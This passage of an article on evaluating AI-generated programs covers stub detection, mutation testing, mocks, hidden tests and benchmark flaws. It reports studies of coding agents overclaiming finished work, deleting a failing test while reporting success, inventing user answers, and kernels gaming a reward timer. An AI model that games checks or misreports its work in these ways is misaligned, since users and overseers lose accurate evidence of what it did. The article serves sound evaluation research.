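Padding can also satisfy a node count. If the stub first assigns a list of 22 zeros to an unused variable, it has exactly 33 nodes and still returns zero.

### Four checks for a new program

Without an original to compare against, an evaluator can apply several checks, starting with those that take the fewest resources and using their results to limit what the later checks must examine.

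The first check is a text search, which takes seconds, works in any programming language, and finds stubs labelled with phrases such as "add logic here" or "not implemented". A person must review each match, because many are harmless. In a web page, `placeholder="0.00"` is the standard way to show a hint in an empty box. A to-do list application may have "todo" in many of its function names. A comment such as "TODO: add dark mode" can appear above a function that does everything the user requested. Searching only the comments removes many of these false matches.

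Next come rules on the syntax tree. One rule flags any function whose body contains nothing but `pass`, a description, a constant return value or an error that reports missing code. Another flags functions that take arguments and ignore all of them:

```python
def ignores_arguments(func):
    names = {a.arg for a in func.args.args if a.arg != "self"}
    used = {n.id for n in ast.walk(func) if isinstance(n, ast.Name)}
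    return bool(names) and not (names & used)
```

This second rule catches `load_expenses`, which never uses the path of the file it is supposed to load. A stub can still pass if it includes a pointless line such as `len(expenses)`.

Both rules also flag good code. If the tracker can save to either a file or a database, a programmer may write a general class, `Storage`, with an empty `save` method, and two specific classes that each supply a real one. The empty method is abstract, meaning that it declares what the specific classes must provide. An interface consists entirely of such declarations. The evaluator should exempt code marked as abstract only if another class supplies the missing code and the program uses that class, since a system could otherwise mark every stub as abstract. A few functions return a constant for good reason, such as `supports_undo()` in a tracker without an undo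 button.

Call tracing records every function that runs while a script uses the program. For an expense tracker, the script enters an expense, saves it, lists the entries and opens the monthly total. The trace can reveal working code that the program never uses. For example, `reports.py` may contain a correct `monthly_total`, which would suggest to someone reading the file that the feature exists, while the window calls a different function that returns zero.

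In *Building to the Test* (2026), two coding agents had to rebuild an existing data table as a reusable library, and 222 hidden tests operated the result in a web browser. A browser test can show that the table sorts correctly, but not whether the library or code written into the test page does the sorting. A trace could show which code ran.

Tracing alone does not find stubs, because a stub runs like any other function when something calls it. It is more useful combined with the syntax rules. A function with a trivial body is suspicious if it runs whenever the user opens the monthly total, while the empty `save` in `Storage` never runs, because the specific classes override it. Code that never runs can also be good. For example, an ordinary session on a Linux machine will not run the code that reports a damaged data file, or a branch that only Windows needs.

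The most expensive check is a form of mutation testing, which means damaging a program on purpose to see whether its tests notice. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Run the tests and keep those that pass.
2. Replace the body of one function with something trivial, such as `return 0`.
3. Run the tests again and record whether any of them fails.
4. Restore the function and move on to the next.

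If no test fails, either the function was already doing nothing or the tests do not check what it does, and a person has to find out which. The result also depends on the replacement value. Replacing the body of the stub `monthly_total` with `return 0` changes nothing, so the check flags it. Replacing it with `return 1` might fail a test that expects a total of zero for a month without expenses, and the check would then miss the stub. It is better to try several values and flag a function if the tests still pass with any one of them.

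This catches more stubs but also raises more false alarms. Functions that write to a log, choose a colour or cache a result can lose their bodies without causing a test to fail. It also flags abstract methods again, because replacing an empty body has no effect, but the trace can be used to exclude them.

The time this takes depends on the number of functions and how long the tests run. Replacing each function once takes 20 minutes with 40 functions and a 30-second test run, but about two weeks on one machine with 2,000 functions and a ten-minute run. Running only the tests that call the altered function can greatly reduce this time.

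The `Database` class could pass all four checks. It contains no marker, its `save` method uses its argument, it runs in ordinary use, and a test would fail if `save` stopped working, because the new expense would be missing from the list. Somebody has to close the program and reopen it to discover that the expenses were not kept.

### Mocks in the tests

The replacement check depends on good tests. If the system being evaluated also writes the tests, they may prove very little:

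```python
def test_monthly_total(mocker):
    mocker.patch("tracker.monthly_total", return_value=42.50)
    assert tracker.monthly_total(expenses, "2026-03") == 42.50
```

The first line of the test replaces `monthly_total` with a mock that always returns 42.50, and the second checks that the mock returns 42.50. The test therefore passes even if the real function returns zero or has an empty body.

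Mocks have a proper use in tests. For example, a test of a payment program should use a mock bank so that it doesn't charge a real card. Heavy use is still a reason to look more closely, and coding agents seem to use mocks more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora, 2026) analysed over 1.2 million commits from 2025, of which agents made 48,563. Agents added mocks in 36 per cent of their commits, compared with 26 per cent for other commits. These must be percentages of the commits that changed tests, since only 23 per cent of all agent commits did so. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of work that developers give to agents, and the counts do not show how many mocks were inappropriate.

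Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, examined whether generated mocks behave like the components they replace. They took 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects, removed everything to do with mocks, and asked six language models and three coding agents to put it back. The missing parts included the mocks themselves, their canned responses and the checks on how the program used them. (Testers also call a canned response a stub, which is a narrower meaning of the word.)

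In the paper's payment example, a program may try a charge up to three times if the bank does not answer. The mock bank times out on the first call and accepts the charge on the second. A correct program then stops, while a faulty one calls the bank a third time. Both report a successful payment, so only a check that the program called the bank exactly twice reveals the fault.

On the Python tasks, the agents' versions passed 86 per cent of the test cases on average. Ning and colleagues also compared the canned responses with reference versions that people had written or checked. The agents averaged only 49 per cent on the F1 score, which combines the share of generated responses that match the reference with the share of reference responses that the agent reproduced. All three agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro. Without an agent, that model passed 86.5 per cent of the test cases and scored 64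 per cent on whether its responses had the right output. More time helped the agents produce tests that ran, within limits, but did not make the mocks more faithful.

The comparison with the references is strict, and some mismatches may be reasonable alternatives. Ning and colleagues therefore also inserted faults into the programs, such as a repeated or missing call, and counted how many the generated checks caught. The agents did no better than the models alone.

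People wrote the programs in this study and the models supplied only parts of the tests, so the 49 per cent does not estimate how much of a generated expense tracker would be fake. The study is relevant to benchmarks that count a system's own tests as evidence, because 86 per cent of test cases passing would look like a good result and nobody would see how poorly the mocks matched the real components.

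### What agents report about their own work

Coding agents usually finish with a summary of what they did. This summary is another proxy for completed work. It is quick to read, but it can be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to mislead. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, and found that they report a request as finished as soon as the code passes their own tests, which sometimes miss errors. The agents completed 95 per cent of requests given singly but 51 per cent in chains. When asked whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53 per cent of the time. Telling an agent that its work was wrong and allowing one repair raised completion in chains to 59 per cent.

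The setting is close to software generation, since each new request builds on code the agent wrote. It suggests that asking an agent whether its tracker is finished will reveal little about stubs its tests missed.

Reports can also contradict what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) studied cases in which agents later admitted that a report was false or unsupported. The most common problem was overstated success. Users needed another 4.3 messages on average to clear up such a problem. The paper also notes that an evaluator who gives credit for stated success may reward the report instead of the work.

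*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) uses a benchmark called OverclaimBench to measure how often agents overclaim in a controlled setting. The benchmark asks an agent to review a collection of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release. The files all fit together in the model's context window, and the agent can open all of them. The evaluation compares the agent's final report with the record of its actions. It counts a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file.

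Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. In 67.9 per cent of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The report was misleading in 80.4 per cent of these incomplete reviews. It claimed a complete review in 52.8 per cent and did not mention the gap in 27.5 per cent. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. About 55 per cent of all runs ended in a misleading report.

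Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their users at least knew that the review had gaps. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate work to subagents, more runs covered every file, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

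Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, since claiming to have finished takes the same effort however long the task is. They did not test this explanation. The rates also depend on the tasks being demanding, as simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The scenarios were developed mainly with Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Most importantly, the agents were reviewing files, and none had to write a program. The study is good evidence that claims of completion need checking, but it does not show how often a generated tracker contains stubs that the agent reports as finished.

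*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 real sessions between developers and coding agents. A language model judged whether the agent had made its work seem more complete or better tested than the record supported. It marked a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going straight into a live product.

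In one session, an agent was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format. It removed a failing test, noted this in its reasoning, and told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick. In another, described in the LessWrong version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. Each time, the agent invented an answer and saved it as the user's decision.

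The study's rate of around 2 per cent for severe misrepresentation of success applies only to the public data. The rate was 1.8 per cent in 4,788 public sessions and 0.1 per cent in 3,627 of Transluce's own, or about 1 per cent overall. The contrast with OverclaimBench is smaller than it looks because Transluce counted only severe cases, and many ordinary sessions give an agent little reason to overstate anything. OverclaimBench used long, tedious tasks and counted every undisclosed gap.

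Transluce's sessions are closer to software generation than file reviews are, because the agents were changing real code. Still, the rate doesn't measure how often agents conceal stubs, because the study combines all kinds of coding work and its judge saw only the conversation record, not the full code. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements and chose not to measure laziness. Such a judge could easily miss the stub in a tracker whose report never mentions that `monthly_total` returns zero.

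A benchmark should give no credit for a system's own report of what it finished, but it can keep the report to check for false claims. If the report lists monthly totals as finished and the evaluator finds only `return 0` in the code for them, the system has left out a feature and made a false claim, and the benchmark can count the two separately.

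## Testing whether the program does what was asked

An evaluator who doesn't trust line counts or the system's own report has to run the program. A run is stronger evidence when it exercises more of the program. The table lists levels of evidence from weakest to strongest. For each level, it gives a degenerate output that can still pass and the check that would expose it.

| Evidence | What can still pass | What would expose it |
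|---|---|---|
| The program starts | A window whose buttons do nothing | A test of any feature |
| It passes tests the system wrote | A stub with a test that expects almost nothing | Tests by somebody else |
| It passes tests the system could read | Answers hard-coded for those tests | Hidden tests with other values |
| It passes hidden tests | A program without the features the tests leave out | Trying every requirement |
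| It meets every requirement when somebody tries it | A program that fails on unusual input | Longer and less orderly use |

### Starting without crashing

Running a generated program catches common faults. Qian and colleagues found that when ChatDev's testing agent ran the programs, missing modules caused 45.76 per cent of the errors, and name errors and failed imports each caused another 15.25 per cent. Many programs with these faults fail before opening a window.

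The check covers only the code that runs at start-up. Python looks up a function's name when it reaches the line that calls it, so a misspelt name behind the expense tracker's save button causes a crash only when somebody presses the button. The result also depends on the evaluator's computer, because a program that needs an extra library starts only where that library is installed. A program with a window keeps running until the user closes it, so the evaluator has to decide how many seconds without a crash count as a success, and a program stuck in an endless loop can also pass.

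### ChatDev's quality score

Qian and colleagues multiply executability by completeness, the share of programs without a placeholder, and by a third measure, consistency, which should show how well the code matches the request. To calculate consistency, a language model converts the request and the code into embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers, and texts with related content tend to get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the two lists,

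consistency = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

This is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. ChatDev's overall score is

quality = 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.8021 = 0.3953,

compared with 0.1523 for MetaGPT and 0.1419 for GPT-Engineer.

None of the three measures involves using a feature. Here is a complete "expense tracker" that would do very well:

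```python
import tkinter as tk

expense_tracker = tk.Tk()
expense_tracker.title("Expense tracker")
enter_expense_date_amount_category = "list entries"
show_total_for_each_month = "keep data when closed"
expense_tracker.mainloop()
```

The program opens an empty window. It gets full marks for completeness because it contains no placeholder, and for executability because it starts. It also repeats the words of the request in its variable names and strings. Qian and colleagues recommend removing comments before calculating consistency, since comments could leak information about the request, but this leaves the variable names and strings in place.

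A system that answered every request with an empty window would score 1 × 1 × c, where c is its average consistency, and would beat ChatDev if c exceeded 0.3953. An evaluator would have to measure c for the empty windows, but this threshold is little more than half of the lowest value that Qian and colleagues report. Their values, including those for versions of ChatDev with parts removed, all lie between 0.74 and 0.80. They mention that averaging the three measures instead of multiplying them gives similar trends. Averaging would lower the threshold to 0.2421.

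Because consistency scores fall in a narrow range, they also hardly affect the ranking. ChatDev's quality score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's. Executability accounts for a factor of 2.12, completeness for 1.16 and consistency for 1.06, so the difference comes mostly from how often the programs start. An easy test of whether consistency measures anything useful is to calculate it for mismatched pairs, such as the tracker's code and the request for a snake game. If mismatched pairs score 0.70, a score of 0.80 for the right pair is weak evidence that the code matches the request.

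Each of the three systems' quality scores is the product of three averages over all the system's programs. Averages do not show whether the same programs did well on each measure, so ChatDev's score of 0.3953 does not mean that about 40 per cent of its programs are satisfactory. Suppose a system writes two programs, one complete but unable to start, the other able to start but full of placeholders. Completeness and executability are both 0.5 and their product is 0.25, yet neither program satisfies both criteria.

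For ChatDev, 56 per cent of the programs have no placeholder and 88 per cent start. The share that meet both conditions could be from 44 per cent, if the failures overlap as little as possible, to 56 per cent, if every program without a placeholder starts. For MetaGPT the range is from zero to 41 per cent. Multiplying the two percentages gives the right share only if the two properties are independent, which is doubtful because replacing a crashing function with a stub can make a program start. Including consistency makes the product harder to interpret, because consistency is a degree of similarity, not a share of programs. To find out how many programs are satisfactory, an evaluator should mark each program on every criterion and count those that pass them all.

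### Opposite rankings for the same two systems

Hong and colleagues also measured executability, and their ranking of the two systems is the reverse.

| | Hong and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 2.25 out of 4 | 0.88 |
| MetaGPT | 3.75 out of 4 | 0.41 |
| Measure | Average grade from people | Share of programs that run |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Requests | 7 | From a collection of 1,200 |

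The scales measure different things. On the four-point scale, 1 means that the program does not work, 2 that it runs but is imperfect, 3 that it is nearly perfect and 4 that it is flawless. So the grade includes some judgement of behaviour, whereas the other measure treats an empty window and a finished game alike. This does not explain the reversal, however. Hong and colleagues give grades for each task in an appendix, and counting every grade of 2 or more as "runs" makes 5 of 7 programs for ChatDev and 7 of 7 for MetaGPT. MetaGPT is still ahead. (The appendix averages are 2.1 and 3.9, and seven whole-number grades cannot average 3.75, so the main table must rest on other or additional grades.)

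The timing of the grades may matter more. In the detailed results for MetaGPT without its repair step, the snake game and the brick breaker each needed a person to correct a type error, yet both have the top grade of 4. That grade means flawless code, so the programs seem to have been graded after the errors were corrected. By contrast, Qian and colleagues count programs that run directly.

On five tasks, MetaGPT's average grade was 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5, which Qian and colleagues used. MetaGPT's agents rely on exchanging structured documents, and a weaker model may produce these less reliably. The seven requests may also have suited MetaGPT. Without the repair step, it averaged 3.67 on them but 3.36 on all 70. Nobody has measured these effects separately, and each team found that its own system did better, so the two papers don't show that either system's programs run more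 often in general.

Later researchers tested both systems on ProgramDev, a set of program-writing tasks scored as success or failure. ChatDev succeeded on 33.3 per cent of the tasks and MetaGPT on 40.0 per cent. An earlier version of these results had 25.0 per cent for ChatDev and 66.0 per cent for MetaGPT, so MetaGPT's lead shrank from 41 percentage points to less than 7. In the newer results ChatDev failed two thirds of the tasks, although 88 per cent of its programs started in Qian and colleagues' evaluation. The two evaluations used different tasks, so subtracting 33.3 from 88 would not give the share of programs that start and then fail.

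### Tests that the system wrote or could read

A program's own tests call its functions, but they may not check what the user asked for. MetaGPT's engineer agent writes its own tests and uses them to repair its code, retrying up to three times. Hong and colleagues print an example in which the user asked for a program for drawing images, but the tests shown cover a colour picker. One checks that the initial colour is black, and the other sets the colour to white and reads it back, so both would pass even if the program could not draw.

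The product-manager agent's requirements document in this example also describes the wrong kind of program: a colour meter, which displays the colour under the mouse pointer, instead of a drawing program. The appendix may have mixed two examples. But if an agent misreads a request, it is likely to write the wrong program and then write tests that confirm the wrong program works.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much agents' own tests miss. The agents' programs passed 93.14 per cent of the tests that the agents had written, but only 59.66 per cent of tests adapted from human-written projects with the same requirements. The agents' tests had higher coverage (the amount of code that runs during testing), with an average of 156 lines per program compared with 142 for the adapted tests. Yet they produced one failure per program while the adapted tests produced ten, which is possible because a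 test can run a line without checking its result.

Benchmarks that supply the tests along with the request give the system a precise description of what the code should do, and people often program this way too. They also allow this:

```python
def monthly_total(expenses, month):
    if month == "2026-03":
        return 42.50
    return 0
```

If the only visible test adds expenses of 12.50 and 30.00 in March 2026 and checks the month's total, a function hard-coded to return 42.50 gets the same score as a working one. The evaluator can tell them apart only by trying another month or other amounts.

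### Designing hidden tests

Keeping the tests hidden is not enough if they repeat the examples in the request, because a system can hard-code those as well. It is better to choose the values when the test runs and to check a relationship that must hold for any of them:

```python
def test_total_rises_by_amount(tracker):
    amount = random.randint(1, 9999) / 100
    before = tracker.total("2026-03")
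    tracker.add("2026-03-14", amount, "food")
    after = tracker.total("2026-03")
    assert round(after - before, 2) == amount
```

A program that only looks up stored answers cannot reliably pass a test that uses random values. An expense tracker that keeps its data only in memory could still pass, so another test should add an expense, close the program, reopen it and check that the expense is still there. The evaluator should record the random values so that anyone can reproduce a failure.

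The `tracker` object is an adapter, a small piece of code that translates `add` and `total` into whatever the generated program uses. Somebody has to write one for each program, unless the request fixes an outer interface, for example by asking that the command `tracker total 2026-03` print a single number. The system then knows how the tests will call the program but not which tests will be run, and it can still organise the code as it likes. However, the request becomes slightly less natural. Tests can also use the program's on-screen interface, as the 222 hidden browser tests in *Building to the Test* do, so that they don't depend on the names of functions inside the program.

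### E2EDevBench

Zeng and colleagues' own benchmark, E2EDevBench, uses an AI agent to do the adapting. They took 50 recent projects from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, ten from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. Each project had more than five source files and tests that ran successfully. A language model removed trivial projects and those that depended on outside services. For the rest, it drafted a list of requirements from the code and the project description, and people then corrected the list. The original projects average 19.2 files, 2,011.5 lines and 119.7 tests.

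The software-generation system receives only the requirements and a sandbox (an isolated environment). A separate agent then rewrites the original tests to fit the finished program. Technical restrictions prevent this agent from changing the program, because it could otherwise make a test pass by repairing the code. Next, a language model receives the requirements, the code and the test results, and marks each requirement as implemented or not. It does this three times, and a requirement counts only if all three verdicts agree.

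The systems were three arrangements of agents, each with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from 2025. One had a single developer agent, another added a tester after the developer, and the third also put a designer before the developer.

| Agents | Model | Tests passed | Requirements implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Flash | 76.6% | 48.5% |
| One agent | Pro | 76.2% | 43.0% |
| Developer, tester | Flash | 75.4% | 45.5% |
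| Developer, tester | Pro | 80.0% | 53.5% |
| Designer, developer, tester | Flash | 67.2% | 22.6% |
| Designer, developer, tester | Pro | 63.3% | 32.8% |

With these older models, the best combination implemented 53.5 per cent of the requirements. The test pass rates are much higher and closer together. With the designer, Flash passed more tests than Pro but implemented fewer requirements. The counts appear to include the agents' own tests, and an agent that overlooks a feature writes no tests for it, so the omission does little to lower the pass rate. The designer with Pro produced by far the most files, 13.7 per project, but came fifth out of six on requirements.

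In a sample of 1,000 unimplemented requirements, the feature was absent in 32.4 per cent of cases and present but behaved wrongly in 34.1 per cent. Another 15.3 per cent depended on something else that had failed, and 11.7 per cent handled only part of what was necessary. Placeholders and stubs made up just 6.4 per cent. A perfect stub detector would therefore have found about one in sixteen of these failures, missing functions that nobody wrote and complete functions with the wrong formula.

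Results varied a good deal between runs. Three runs of the developer-and-tester arrangement with Pro all implemented the same 796 requirements, while another 526 succeeded in only one run. The published rates imply about 58.5 requirements per project, or roughly 2,925 in total, so only about 27 per cent worked every time, although Zeng and colleagues call the overlap high. Runs implemented half of the requirements on average, but a user gets only one program, and which requirements work in it varies from run to run.

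The original projects and their tests are public, so a model could have seen them during training and memorised the answers. Zeng and colleagues checked for this by comparing projects from the first quarter of 2025 with older ones, since the models' training data ended in January 2025. The average implementation rate was 42 per cent on the newer projects and 40 per cent on those from 2024. If memorisation had helped much, the models should have done worse on the newer projects. However, there are only ten newer projects, and some may date from January and so could have been in the training data. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a large effect but cannot rule out a small one.

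The model that marks the requirements reads code and test results but does not use the program. On 546 requirements, its verdicts matched those of three computer science students in 76 to 84 per cent of cases, nearly as often as the students agreed with one another (78 to 88 per cent). Using the program, for example by opening an expense tracker, entering an expense for each category and reading the totals, would give more direct evidence but would be much slower with nearly 60 requirements per project. Even then, a tester who entered only sensible values could miss code that handles the ordinary case but ignores errors and unusual input, to which Zeng and colleagues trace 12.5 per cent of the failures.

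### What a program scores for doing nothing

A test suite can give credit to a program with no features at all. Imagine ten hidden tests for the expense tracker, four of which check the following:

- The list is empty when the program first starts.
- The total is zero for a month without expenses.
- A negative amount does not appear in the list.
- A deleted expense no longer appears in the list.

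A program that always shows an empty list and a total of zero passes all four tests and scores 40 per cent. Each test is sensible, but a tracker that refuses every amount will pass a test that checks whether it refuses negative ones. Such checks should be combined with their opposites. For example, the test should enter a valid amount and a negative one, and pass only if the first appears and the second does not.

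Tests for repairs have the same weakness in a stronger form. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to change existing code to solve 500 real problems from Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests for each problem. Some fail before a correct repair and pass afterwards. Others pass before and after, to check that the repair breaks nothing. If a problem had 2 tests in the first group and 48 in the second, an agent that changed nothing would pass 96 per cent of them. The benchmark gives no credit unless every test passes, so this agent would score zero.

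All-or-nothing scoring is too severe for most whole programs. If a system implements each of 58 requirements with an independent probability of 95 per cent, only about 5 per cent of its programs will meet all 58. Benchmarks for whole programs therefore tend to report the share of tests passed. Readers then need to know what an empty program would score, which the evaluator can find by running one through the tests before any real system. If the empty program scores 40 per cent, a system that scores 55 per cent is 15 points above that baseline, out of a possible 60. Rewriting the four weak tests is better than subtracting 40 points from every score, because a real tracker may fail some of the tests that an empty one passes.

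### Missing results and the denominator

A system may run out of time, return an empty folder or produce a program that stops the test tool from working. Suppose it returns nothing for 10 of 50 requests and passes 70 per cent of the tests on each of the other 40. Its average score is 70 per cent if only the delivered programs count, and 56 per cent if the missing ones count as zero. The lower figure better reflects what users received. Leaving out the missing programs also rewards a system that returns nothing when a request is hard.

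Omissions can be harder to notice within a single program. Test tools usually load a whole file of tests before running any of them, so if the file refers to a function that the program lacks, loading fails and none of the file's tests run. An evaluator who divides the number of tests passed by the number that ran will leave that file out of the score. It is safer to divide by a number of tests fixed in advance.

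When the three verdicts on a requirement disagree, E2EDevBench keeps the requirement in the total but does not count it as implemented. For the best combination, an average of 31.30 requirements per project were implemented, 16.14 were not, and about 11 remained undecided. Leaving out the undecided ones would have raised its implementation rate from 53.5 to 66.0 per cent.

The rates imply 58.5 requirements per project for four of the six combinations, but 56.0 for the single agent with Flash and 56.6 for the designer arrangement with Flash, possibly because a few results were missing from those two rows. A larger uncertainty comes from the adapted tests, which number about 25 per program, compared with 119.7 in the average original. The adapting agent may have merged some tests and sensibly dropped others that concerned internal details. But if it also dropped tests for features that the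 new program lacked, the 59.66 per cent pass rate is too high. Dividing the tests passed by the original 119.7 would give 12.6 per cent, which is surely too low, so the result depends heavily on how the missing tests are counted.

Leaving tasks out is reasonable when the evaluator's equipment is at fault and the omission applies to every system. The research group Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems because it could validate only those on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. It did not choose the 16 omissions based on which model did badly.

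### Tests that reject correct programs

Stricter tests are not always better, because they can fail a correct program by requiring details that the request never mentioned. SWE-bench Verified was well placed to avoid this problem, since three experienced engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select its 500. It became a standard measure of AI coding ability after its release in August 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and advised other developers to do the same.

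The decision followed an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. A solution that did the same work under another name failed before any test ran.
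- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. One human-written change had fixed three faults in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent. The best published result was already 80.9 per cent, so the last few points of difference between leading models were weak evidence of differences in their ability to repair software.

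Over-strict tests can inflate scores as well as lower them, because they favour a model that has memorised the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. A model that has memorised public code in training will score higher than its performance on new work would justify, even without any attempt to cheat. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark separately and also labels it "Flawed".

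OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Over-strict tests and incomplete descriptions were again among the main faults, but some tests were too lenient and accepted partial repairs. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. Frontier models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that top score must come from broken tasks.

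The earlier audit could not have found many lenient tests, because it looked only at problems that a model had failed to solve consistently. Checking failed programs can reveal tests that reject correct work, but to find tests that accept wrong programs, an audit also has to check the programs that passed.

Both audits concern changes to existing programs, where a test writer at least knows the surrounding code. Tests for a whole program are more likely to reject correct work, because its design is entirely open. Even the human-written originals passed only 81.0 per cent of RepoCraft's adapted tests. Running the original through a benchmark is useful, but it will pass any tests that were written for it and run unchanged, however narrow they are. For example, `get_annotation` caused no trouble for the repair that introduced it. A better check is to have two or three programmers write the expense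 tracker independently from the same request, confirm by hand that each version works, and run the hidden tests on all of them. If a working version fails, the evaluator should look first for a fault in the test or its adapter.

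## Measuring speed

"Runtime" can mean how long a system takes to write a program or how long the finished program takes to carry out a task. Someone who asks for an expense tracker waits once for it to be written, then again each time they open the monthly total. The easiest way to shorten either time is to do less work. A system needs only seconds to write a program that opens an empty window, and the stub `monthly_total` runs faster than any function that adds up real expenses.

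### How long the system takes to write a program

Qian and colleagues timed the three systems in their comparison.

| | Time | Tokens | Programs that start | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 15.6 s | 7,183 | 36% | 0.142 |
| ChatDev | 148.2 s | 22,949 | 88% | 0.395 |
| MetaGPT | 154.0 s | 29,279 | 41% | 0.152 |

GPT-Engineer, the single-agent system, took about a tenth as long as the other two and had the lowest quality score. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that several agents need more time and tokens than one, but consider the benefits more important.

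Dividing time by quality does not solve the problem. GPT-Engineer still ranks first, at 110 seconds per unit of quality, against 375 for ChatDev and 1,011 for MetaGPT. Its quality score is a little over a third of ChatDev's, but it takes only about a tenth of the time. A very short time can make up for almost any defect. A system that produced an empty window in two seconds and scored 0.40 for it would need only five seconds per unit of quality.

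Speed has some value, because GPT-Engineer can write nine programs in the time ChatDev takes to write one, and at least one of the nine may well start. But a system that fails a request once is likely to fail it again, and nine trackers that all lack a monthly total don't help a user who needs that total.

Hong and colleagues report much longer times for their seven tasks: 762 seconds for ChatDev, 503 for MetaGPT without its repair step and 541 with it. ChatDev is 41 per cent slower than the full MetaGPT in these results, but 4 per cent faster in the other paper. Most of the difference between the papers probably comes from the models. ChatDev used a similar number of tokens in both, but about 25 per second with GPT-4 and 155 per second with GPT-3.5. Elapsed time therefore depends heavily on how fast the model's provider returns answers, which can also change with the load on its servers.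 A fair comparison needs the same model for every system, with the runs interleaved so that server slowdowns affect all of them.

The text of the MetaGPT paper gives the system's time as 503 seconds and its executability grade as 3.75, but these figures belong to different versions. The version graded 3.75 took 541 seconds. The repair step added the other 38 seconds, or about 27 seconds of machine time for each human correction it saved. A person could easily take longer than that to read the error message, yet a ranking by generation time would still place the version without repairs higher.

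Cost can mislead in the same way. When Hong and colleagues removed roles from MetaGPT, the version with only the engineer was the cheapest, at $0.92, but its programs did not work and needed ten corrections. The version with four roles cost $1.39, got the top grade and needed 2.5 corrections.

### Time per verified requirement

It makes sense to compare generation times only between programs that do the same things. One way to approach this is to count the requirements that pass hidden tests and calculate

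time per verified requirement = total time of all runs / requirements verified in those runs.

When speed is measured as time per verified requirement, an empty window cannot score well however quickly it appears, because it meets no requirements. Runs that crash or return nothing still add their time to the total. Unlike tokens per line, the measure does not improve when a system adds padding. Replacing time with money gives a cost per verified requirement, which neither of the two papers reports.

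Time per requirement met can still favour a system that does only the easy part. Suppose an expense tracker has four requirements: entering expenses, listing them, showing monthly totals and saving the data. One system meets the first two in 20 seconds, or 10 seconds per requirement. Another meets all four in 120 seconds, or 30 seconds per requirement. The first system scores better, but its tracker shows no monthly totals and loses all the data when the user closes it.

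The safer measure is the time until all four requirements pass, including reruns and any repairs by a person. If somebody needs an hour to add the two features the faster system left out, that system's total time is an hour and 20 seconds. Measuring human repairs is expensive, so an evaluator may instead report each system's own time alongside the share of requirements it met, and call one system better only when it is at least as good on both.

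### How fast the finished program runs

The best evidence on the speed of finished programs comes from kernels, which are small programs that a graphics processor (GPU) runs on many pieces of data at once, for example to multiply two matrices. A kernel's speedup is a baseline program's running time divided by the kernel's, so 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

Many of these studies use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each come with a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model on these tasks by reinforcement learning, with the measured speedup as its reward. In their first implementation, the timer covered only the main queue of GPU work, and 82 of the 250 generated programs exploited this by running work in other queues. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the computation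 was no faster.

Li and colleagues found that better instructions to the model were not enough, so they changed the timer to stop only after all the work had finished. They also dealt with several other exploits. The trained model's final average speedup was 3.12x and its median was 1.42x. The average is higher because a few programs had extremely large speedups, including one of 120x.

Nobody had asked the model to deceive the timer, but the reward encouraged it to. Outside users on GitHub found another flaw, which let programs delay the computation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped.

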